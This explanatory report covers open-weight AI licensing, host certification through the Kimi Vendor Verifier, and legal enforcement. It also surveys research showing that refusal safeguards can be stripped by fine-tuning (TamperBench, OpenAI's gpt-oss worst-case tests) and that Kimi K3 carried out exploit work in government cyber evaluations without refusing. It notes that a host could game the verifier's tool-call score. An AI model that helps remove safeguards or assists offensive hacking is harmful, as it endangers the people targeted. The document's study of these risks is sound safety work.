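Clause 4 exempts two groups from both rules. One is companies that use K3 internally, without making the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to anyone else. The other is anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". The licence does not define these partners or set out how a host becomes one.

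The exemption for partners' customers makes certification commercially valuable. Buying access from a certified partner would let the supermarket chain avoid negotiating with Moonshot and let a very popular app avoid displaying the name. Together AI (2026), a host that announced a partnership with Moonshot in July, advertises that customers who fine-tune Kimi models can remove the attribution.

Clause 5 disclaims all warranties and liability. The licence has no clause on how Moonshot could end the permission or on which country's law applies.

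Earlier Kimi licences had fewer requirements. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the display rule to the July 2025 licence of Kimi K2, which was labelled a modified MIT licence and had no rule for hosts. He credits Moonshot with describing K3 as "open weight" and never as "open source". Some people had called K2's display rule incompatible with the Open Source Definition, and Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked a mailing list of open-source licensing specialists what they thought of it. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to show the author's name or logo.

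Moonshot AI can change its terms with each model. Its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a separate licence, "kimi-k3.1-pro", so a host can't assume the K3 terms also cover the newer model.

### What Moonshot gets from hosts

Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from hosting K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The talks were then at an early stage. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

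The same article reports that the negotiators had not settled how to divide the revenue, what usage data Moonshot would receive, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. (Tokens are small pieces of text, and hosts use them to measure and bill use.) Revenue is hard to attribute when a large customer buys K3 as one item in a cloud contract worth tens of millions of dollars. An audit could also expose information about the host's customers. Google has less of this problem with phones because it can charge for each device.

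Microsoft's customers could use K3 before any such deal. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Fireworks AI hosted the model while Microsoft's platform handled purchasing, identity and billing. By late October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis was tracking Amazon's Bedrock service as one of K3's hosts.

Moonshot's bargaining power depends on how much hosts want this model. Hosts can instead offer DeepSeek V4 Pro under the MIT licence or Tencent's Hy4 preview under the Apache License, and neither licence requires a large host to pay or sign anything further. 华尔街见闻 therefore regards 30% as the most Moonshot can ask while its model is ahead, and expects Moonshot's position to weaken once a cheaper or more freely licensed model catches up. A phone maker that refuses Google's terms has no comparable substitute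 for the Play Store.

### Withholding a name and requiring one

Google withholds the Android name from incompatible devices, so customers who see the name on a phone can expect that phone to run Android apps, and makers that want the name have a reason to make their devices compatible.

Moonshot's clause 3 instead requires large enough products to display the model's name. A customer who sees "Kimi K3" in an app learns which model the product uses or derives from, but not whether the host runs the model correctly, whether anyone has altered it, or whether Moonshot has checked it. The rule also covers derivative works, so a large enough product would still have to display the name even if the company had fine-tuned K3 until it behaved quite differently.

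Meta's naming rules for Llama apply to products of any size. Since Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve another model, and then releases that model, must also put "Llama" at the start of its name. Nvidia followed this rule when it named Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek did not follow it when it released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it built on a Llama model, in January 2025.

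These rules give developers credit and publicity, and they can also help customers. A company that has decided not to use Chinese models, for example, would want to know that a product runs on Kimi. But a compulsory name gives hosts no reason to improve their service, because good and bad hosts alike must display it. It may even harm the developer, since customers who use a badly run copy named "Kimi K3" may blame the model.

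The phrase "certified inference partner" is closer to Google's use of the Android name, because Moonshot can refuse to let a company use it. What a customer can learn from it depends on the test a company must pass to be certified.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Like gpt-oss, Kimi models have given different results on different hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how the company learned this after users of Kimi K2 Thinking reported odd benchmark scores. Many hosts had used the wrong settings, but a later comparison of several hosts found wide differences that settings alone did not explain. Moonshot worried that customers would blame the model for faults in the hosts' software.

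Price does little to help customers choose a host. When Moonshot released K3's weights, the marketplace OpenRouter offered the model from seven hosts, and most charged the same as Moonshot, according to Willison.

Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its K2.6 model in 2026. It has six checks:

| Check | What the host's copy must do | Faults the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce Moonshot's limits on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are | Wrong or ignored settings |
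| OCRBench | Read text in images, in a quick test of about five minutes | Broken image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about many kinds of image | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems with long answers | Faults in the model's working memory, and accuracy lost by compressing the weights |
| K2VV ToolCall | Use tools when the official service does, in the correct format | Faults in the software that handles tool requests |
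| SWE-Bench | Carry out complete programming tasks | Faults that affect long tasks with many steps |

A host must pass pre-verification before it starts the other checks. Moonshot has published all of them except SWE-Bench, which needs an isolated environment to run the programs the model writes.

When Moonshot released K2.6, it estimated that a full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. Any company that sells access to such a model can afford this. K3 is much larger and needs more powerful hardware.

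Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before launch. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, from another host, Baseten, describes passing the verifier as an essential early milestone. Baseten then repeated the test as it made the service faster, to check that the changes had not reduced accuracy. In its experience, most faults come from the ordinary software that prepares requests and interprets answers, rather than from hosts compressing the weights, which is the popular explanation.

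DigitalOcean had the same experience with K3. Its service at first failed 30 of the verifier's tests, 26 of them because DigitalOcean had not built the K3 feature that lets developers add tools during a conversation. The service accepted requests to add tools without an error message, but the model could not use them. DigitalOcean fixed the faults and then passed Moonshot's full set of tests.

Its engineers also found that they could cheat by making the model call a tool in every request that offered one. This would have raised the score because that part of the test had no case where the model should decline to call a tool. They rejected the idea because real customers would have received tool calls they did not need, but a host that cared only about the certificate might have used it.

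In another case, DigitalOcean rejected any request with a temperature other than 1, since K3 always runs at 1. Moonshot told it to accept any value from 0 to 1, even though the model ignores the value. The correction was minor, but it shows that hosts depend on Moonshot's interpretation of its own rules, as phone makers depend on Google's.

The work can also help people who never deal with a certified host. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used an earlier version of the verifier to look for tool-call faults in vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models. When vLLM's developers fix such a fault, everyone who installs the new version benefits. New hardware adds places where faults can appear. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips.

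### How the tool-call score works

A tool call is a request from the model to the software around it, for example to search the web or run a program. Assistants make many such calls during a long task, so one fault can ruin it.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the documentation of the earlier version, explains the scoring. Moonshot sends the same 4,000 requests to its own service and to the host, and records whether each response ends in a tool call. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made. Recall is the share of the official service's tool calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

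F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the official service calls a tool in 500 of 1,000 requests and the host does so in 480, with 450 requests in common. The host made 30 calls that the official service did not, and missed 50 that the official service made.

- Precision is 450 ÷ 480, or about 0.94.
- Recall is 450 ÷ 500, or 0.90.
- F1 is about 0.92.

A real host would be unlikely to score so well, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot's own service averaged an F1 of only 76% in repeated tests with K2 Thinking, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. For another, more consistent version of K2, the service averaged 84% and the pass mark was 80%.

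The results from November 2025 include an example of a fault. A host called Chutes scored 68.1% on K2 Thinking. It called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while the official service did so in 1,958. These figures put its recall at about 98% and its precision at about 52%. Chutes called a tool in nearly all the requests where the official service did, and in about 1,700 where the official service did not.

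F1 measures only whether the model called a tool, so the official service and the host's copy still match if one searches the web and the other runs a calculator. A second measure, schema accuracy, tracks how many of the host's calls had the format the tool requires. Together AI passed on F1 for K2 Thinking, but about 15% of its calls had the wrong format. Neither measure would detect a useless search query in a correctly formatted call.

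### A faithful copy need not be safe

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for an open-source toolkit's version of the test, describes it as a check of whether a host faithfully reproduces the official service. A faithful copy will also help with a cyberattack if the original model does.

None of the six checks measures how the model responds to harmful requests. A host could fine-tune K3 to stop refusing them and still pass, as long as the model remained as good at mathematics, image reading, programming and tool use. Adding a good filter against misuse would not raise a host's score, and might lower it if the filter blocked legitimate requests.

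A safety certificate would need different evidence. An examiner could send harmful requests to the host and count the refusals, then check how the host identifies customers, detects misuse and responds to complaints. The security review in the GLM-5.3 licence might cover these areas, but only the largest hosts have to pass it.

The compatibility test for gpt-oss hosts also checks fidelity, including details such as how a host formats tool calls. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page lists a guide to the test, "Verifying gpt-oss implementations". *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac* describes how Willison ran one of OpenAI's evaluations on a laptop with the smaller gpt-oss model. The evaluation consisted of 30 mathematics questions, each repeated eight times, and took about three and a half hours.

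OpenAI's licence does not require hosts to take the test, and a host that fails can keep selling the model. Publicity may be enough to get many faults fixed. Willison (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis updated its comparison of hosts two weeks after gpt-oss came out, to include repairs the hosts had made since its first results.

### What a developer could enforce in court

Most software licences rest on copyright, which lets the owner attach conditions to permission to copy. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright as well as breach a contract. Moonshot's licence also grants permission "subject to the following conditions", so Moonshot could argue that breaking them infringes copyright, if copyright protects the weights.

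Whether copyright protects the weights is uncertain. American law requires a human author and some creativity, and hard work or expense is not enough. Engineers choose the training data, the model's design and many settings, but a program calculates the weights. Moonshot could argue that its engineers' choices shaped the result, much as an editor's choices shape an anthology. A host could answer that nobody chose any of the numbers. Copyright is more likely to protect the code and documentation, but hosts can avoid much of Moonshot's code by running the weights with other software.

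The EU has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to assemble. It fits model weights poorly because it protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data. A Chinese company with no European establishment also would not normally qualify for it.

If copyright does not protect its weights, Moonshot must rely on contract, which binds only people who have agreed to it. In the American case *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court enforced the terms that came in a box of software against the buyer, but observed that they would not bind someone who found a copy in the street. Copyright would still have limited what the finder could do with that software. Someone who found a copy of unprotected weights might not be restricted by either copyright or contract.

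Clause 1 requires every copy to include the notice, which is meant to cover later holders. Someone who receives a complete copy can read the terms, and might accept them by using the model. But if one person deletes the notice and shares the file, the next person may never see any terms. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from its official pages, which gives it better evidence of agreement, but only for people who download it there.

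If a host signs a separate agreement, Moonshot can enforce it as an ordinary contract, whether or not copyright protects the weights. This gives Moonshot a good reason to want signatures, apart from the money.

Trademark law applies whether or not someone has agreed to any terms, and however they obtained the file. Moonshot could use its trademark rights against a host that sold a different model as Kimi K3 or falsely claimed to be a certified partner. It generally could not use those rights to stop a host from truthfully saying that it runs Kimi K3, or from selling the same model under another name.

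Trademark law therefore supports Google's use of a name much better than Moonshot's or Meta's. Google uses its trademark for its intended purpose, to keep the Android name off other companies' products. A developer needs copyright or a contract to make someone display a name. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court refused to let a company use trademark law against a seller that had copied an uncopyrighted television series without crediting its makers.

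Requiring products to display the name may also weaken it as a trademark. In the United States, a trademark owner can lose its rights if it lets others use the mark without controlling the quality of their products. A developer that requires its name on thousands of products it has never tested runs some risk of losing those rights. A certificate reduces the risk because the owner checks quality before it lets a host use the name.

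A developer cannot act on even a sound legal claim if it does not know about the breach. In March 2026 the company behind the coding tool Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5. The company acknowledged the source after a user noticed a Kimi identifier in the software's traffic. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership, so no legal dispute followed. If the company had changed the identifier, outsiders might not have noticed.

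### A certificate from a neutral body

Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presented the test as a way to choose hosts on performance as well as cost and speed. The same newsletter promoted Moonshot's own service as much better at tool calls, citing an outside evaluation by Andon Labs. The claim may be right, and Moonshot lets others repeat most of its tests. But a host that Moonshot fails, or refuses to make a partner, has no one else to appeal to.

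Certified Kubernetes is an established alternative. Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many computers. Google created it and gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit within the Linux Foundation. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller companies sell competing versions, and the foundation has certified such products since 2017.

To certify a Kubernetes product, a company runs a published set of tests on it and submits the results, which anyone can read. If the foundation accepts them, the company may use the "Certified Kubernetes" mark and put "Kubernetes" in the product's name. It must renew the certificate every year with a recent version of the software. Customers can run the same tests, so a false result is likely to be discovered. A company may still sell an incompatible version under another name. The EU's General Court preferred this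 kind of restriction to a ban on Android forks.

A neutral body could certify hosts of Kimi, gpt-oss and other open-weight models in much the same way. Since the weights are public, it could run its own reference copy instead of depending on the developer's service. It could also use one procedure for every developer's models, so hosts wouldn't have to learn a different scheme for each.

Models would still be harder to certify than Kubernetes products. A model's answers to the tests are less predictable than those of a correct Kubernetes product, so the examiner has to send many requests and set a pass mark that allows for chance. A host can also change its service after passing, for example by switching to more heavily compressed weights when demand is high. To detect this, an examiner would have to test through ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times. Moonshot has said it will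 keep a public leaderboard of hosts' results, which would help if it tests often enough.

Developers may not want to give up control of certification. Google handed Kubernetes to a foundation but kept control of Android's compatibility programme, which was tied to its apps and search business. Moonshot wants revenue from hosts and can offer certification as part of a commercial deal. A certificate from a neutral body would be more credible to customers, but Moonshot could no longer refuse it to a competent host that would not pay.

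### Hosts that need customers and users who do not

Certification works best on companies that sell K3 openly. Moonshot can find them because they need to advertise. They want early access to the next model and technical help running it, and their customers may ask for proof of quality. Together AI tells its customers that Moonshot has validated the quality of its K3 service, and has committed to offering all of Moonshot's future open-weight models.

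A contract with Moonshot can also make hosts easier for governments to regulate. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that American courts would let the government ban downloading and using a Chinese model, because the law might exempt the download as a transfer of information. A revenue-sharing agreement is more clearly a business transaction, so the US Commerce Department could try to block it under its rules on technology from foreign adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. A host might therefore have to drop K3 because it signed the agreement to become an approved host.

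Companies that use K3 only for themselves have less reason to care about certification. The licence exempts them from the separate agreement and the display rule. They may still run the verifier to check that their own copy works, but nobody can take away their customers if the copy fails.

People who want to misuse the model need no certificate either. K3's size limits who can run it. DigitalOcean uses servers with eight chips that have 288 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own such a machine, but they can rent one, and smaller open-weight models run on a laptop. A criminal group that runs K3 for its own attacks is not a hosting business, so clause 2 does not require it to sign anything. The group would break the duty in clause 1 to obey the law, but a claim for breach of licence is unlikely to deter people who already risk prison for the attacks.

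## Do safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A licence won't stop a criminal group from running a downloaded model, so the only protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights. Most of that protection is refusal training, which users can remove. Filters that run alongside a model are even easier to avoid, because whoever runs it can leave them off. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but the best evidence for it comes from small models and one subject, biology.

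### Why a download is harder to protect than a hosted service

Customers of a hosted service can look for wording that gets past its safeguards, but someone who runs a downloaded model can also change the model and switch off the company's filters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. They call filters that run outside the model trivial to disable, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards inside any model. They think developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning so laborious that fewer people attempt it.

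Most users don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because one person can alter a model and share the result. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of 2025, Casper said that about 7,000 openly shared models had had their safeguards deliberately removed by their makers. Many people probably want such models for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or avoiding needless refusals. But some of the harm is well documented. Casper and his co-authors report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

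When a developer also publishes the base model, as Meta and Google have done, users can skip the safety-tuned variant and train the base model to follow instructions themselves.

If the owner of a certified Android phone installs another operating system, the phone gets a lower Play Integrity verdict, and a banking app may refuse to run. But an AI model whose refusals have been removed works as well as before, and its user doesn't need any service that would check for the change.

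### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, but tested them under different conditions, so the results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained five of them, all versions of a Llama 3 model, to resist tampering.

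Two of the nine kinds of tampering used harmless training data to imitate a company adapting a model for ordinary work. The other seven were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. For each combination of model and method, the researchers searched through 40 trials for the most harmful result.

The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They also tested each model on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, and excluded any result where the exam score had fallen by more than a tenth. Without this rule, the search can produce a model that complies with everything but has lost most of its abilities. When they maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

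Every model failed the test, and each model's worst result was above 0.74. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, but much less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore make it less safe without intending to.

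The special defences made little difference. The researchers applied seven of them to three models each and repeated the attacks. Two defences cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to below 10%, about the level of guessing, but the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Four others changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models. The best of the five ready-made versions lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it scored 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model.

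Some defences worked against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. Booster, for example, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. Such a defence could help a company whose training data accidentally contains some harmful text. No defence kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version of the attack.

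Withholding the base model is not an important protection against people willing to tamper, because the study found no large difference between tuned and base models after tampering. The worst score was 0.85 for the tuned version of Qwen3-4B and 0.89 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the tuned versions usually ended up more harmful than the base models, apparently because they gave better answers.

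Hossain and colleagues measured whether an answer was convincing, not whether it would help anyone cause harm, and models this small contain limited dangerous knowledge. Their few tests on larger models found the same weakness. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so altering it takes far more hardware. Fewer people can do that, but if one of them publishes the altered model, others can use it without repeating the work.

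### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If refusals can be removed, a developer needs to know how dangerous its model would be without them. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They trained it on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, a kind of security contest.

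OpenAI compared the results with the "High" threshold in its safety policy, above which it requires stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the threshold. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

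OpenAI also asked whether the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

OpenAI's fine-tuning test is better evidence for a release decision than a count of refusals, because its results still apply after someone removes the model's refusals. OpenAI used its own advanced training methods, which few attackers could match. But the company was judging its own product, and the test could not account for better fine-tuning methods or tools that people might later combine with the same weights.

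The conclusion also applied only to gpt-oss. OpenAI could publish those weights because the model was not very dangerous even at its worst. A stronger model might fail the same test, and within a year open-weight models had become much better at hacking.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

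The evaluation used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
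|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 completed one full attack on a simulated company network. The two institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built in for an attacker to find.

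K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or carrying out offensive operations during the tests. This happened before the weights were public, without any outsider needing to alter them. Hosting a model gives its developer the chance to block such work, but the developer still has to build effective safeguards.

The comparison with American models needs care for the same reason. The institutes switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to the public keep them on. The table therefore doesn't show how much help an ordinary customer could get. An attacker without special access might have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocked the request.

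UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. These limits affect the finding about safeguards less, because a model that carries out an attack in a test has not refused.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano and colleagues found its refusals easy to get past, and they cite a September CAISI assessment that ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected defenders in April, did so in 56.

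In the same article, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Defenders were also using the model to find and fix flaws.

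### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training teaches a model not to give answers that its weights still contain. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning those answers by removing documents on dangerous subjects from the pre-training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

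The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had generated from papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then screened the rest for removal. This used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless.

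The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats. On a version of the test that did not show the possible answers together, they did no better than chance. Their general abilities were not noticeably worse.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. The filtered models still resisted it better than models with defences added after pre-training. According to Casper, those added defences usually hold for a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best.

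The filtered models also did not recover the missing knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless encyclopaedia articles. But the same fine-tuning soon undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects after it has learned them.

Filtering protected much less well when the missing information was supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, because they could still use a text about a subject filtered out of their training data. A model that can search the web could get the missing information the same way. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood being fine-tuned and then given the relevant passage with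 each question.

The researchers observed that someone who can find the right document with a search engine may not need the model. This is reasonable when the person needs a single fact from a single paper, but it is less reassuring when a capable model can find, compare and explain many technical papers for someone who could not understand them alone.

There are other reasons for caution about the result. The questions were mostly multiple choice and tested harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so the scores are only a rough guide to whether a model could help with a weapon. The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which was more than earlier studies had tried, but a well-funded group could do far more.

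Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI tried a form of data filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The researchers suspect the details of the method matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders cannot tell why one attempt worked and another did not.

The same review also concludes that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering has not produced lasting protection when developers removed narrower scientific topics or tried to change a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can comply with a harmful request without having been trained on harmful conversations.

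Hacking is an especially difficult case because defenders and attackers need to find the same flaws and understand how the software works. A developer could remove most of the material on dangerous biological viruses from the training data and still have a good general assistant, but removing everything useful for hacking would probably make the model bad at programming.

### How much hacking ability Kimi K3.1 Pro lost

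In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to remove some of the hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro. It took cyber-related data out of the text and practice tasks used to train the model but kept general programming skills, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

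Moonshot also trained a similar version without the removal, so the effect can be measured. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%, but it kept about five-sixths of that version's improvement over K3. Most of the new hacking ability evidently came from training that Moonshot did not remove, perhaps because a model that gets better at programming and long tasks also gets better at attacking software.

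The removal also came late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added after pre-training. K3's weights had been public since July, so Moonshot could not have changed what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before pre-training began, so their evidence of resistance to fine-tuning does not necessarily apply to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's two scores compare the models as trained and do not measure how much of the missing ability someone could restore with further training.

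Moonshot had promised that the release would not make the best freely available hacking model any better. It did not aim to make K3.1 Pro harmless. By its own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash without the removal, but scored lower after it. If these figures are right, Moonshot kept its promise.

OpenAI had used a similar comparison for gpt-oss, and it has the same weakness. If every developer measures its model against the best public one, a single less careful release raises the limit for all of them, even though each developer can reasonably argue that one more model at an existing level adds little danger. OpenAI also used a fixed threshold, which does not move when a competitor publishes something more dangerous.

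Moonshot may have had other reasons for the removal. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that help find software flaws. A model with less hacking ability might be easier to release abroad under such rules. Moonshot's published figure was still more useful than Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, because Moonshot reported what the model could do both with and without the measure.

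### Which safeguards belong in which layer

A developer should choose safeguards for the open layer on the assumption that some users will try to remove them. UK AISI's 2025 overview, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, considers two measures among the most important for open-weight models: choosing the training data carefully, and giving auditors full access to the model before release so that they can alter it as an attacker would. Careful data selection makes the model less dangerous if its refusals are removed, and the audit helps the developer decide whether the model is safe enough to publish.

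Refusal training still belongs in a downloadable model. Most people use a model without modifying it, and refusals can prevent accidental harm or deter someone with little skill or patience from misusing it. Separately published filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard can help in the same ways. But neither should count as a reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous without them.

| Safeguard | Download run privately | Open weights at an inference provider | Developer's hosted service |
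|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Remains, but the user can supply the information or train the model further | Remains, unless the provider or a customer adds it | Remains, and the developer controls further training |
| Refusal training | Lasts until the user removes it | Lasts if the provider runs an unaltered copy | Customers cannot remove it, but may get around it |
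| Filters on requests and answers | Optional | The provider decides | The developer decides |
| Monitoring for misuse and closing accounts | None | The provider can do it | The developer can do it |
| Checking who customers are | None | The provider can do it | The developer can do it |

Monitoring and customer checks exist only where a company runs the model for other people. Filters can run anywhere, but someone with a private copy can switch them off. An inference provider can apply all three to open weights, but a customer who dislikes them can switch providers or run the model on a rented machine. A developer has more control through its own service, as long as its strongest model is not available anywhere else. Anthropic's separation of Fable and Mythos depends on this.

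O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a hosted model's training data and let the model consult a separate database of that knowledge only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get help that an anonymous customer could not. A developer might also publish the filtered weights and keep the database on its own servers, much as Google publishes Android's code but keeps some of the services behind its apps to itself. Withholding the database would protect the public only if its contents were hard to find elsewhere, because anyone who had the documents could give them to the downloaded model.

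## What can a developer still withdraw after release?

Nobody can recall published Android code or published model weights, because Google's licence for the code is irrevocable and a developer cannot reach other people's stored copies of a model. The owner of either can still withhold licences, the use of its names, hosted access and future versions. Losing these can ruin a phone maker's plans, because old Android code loses much of its value without apps and updates. It matters far less to someone misusing a downloaded model, because the model keeps the abilities it had on the day of release.

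### What the owner can refuse at each layer

An AI developer can delete a model's weights from its download page. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can also remove copies that others have uploaded. Bengio and colleagues consider such removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but determined users can still get the file from someone who kept it.

Google can refuse to license its apps and the Android name for new phones. Losing the apps does far more damage than losing the name, as Huawei learned in 2019, because a phone without the name still works as before. A developer has the most power to withdraw a model it hosts itself, because customers have no copy and lose access as soon as the developer switches it off.

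Any of these owners can also withhold future versions, which mainly affects organisations that build openly on someone else's model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for publishing training data and methods as well as weights, warns that such an organisation may reach a dead end if the developer stops releasing models or tightens the licence, because the organisation can keep training its old copy but cannot build a successor.

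### Why old weights keep their value

Google can make old Android code nearly worthless for a new phone without withdrawing it. A maker could still build a phone with Android 9, but it would lack the Play Store. Some newer apps would not run on it even if the owner found them elsewhere, and attackers have had years to study the flaws that Google has since fixed.

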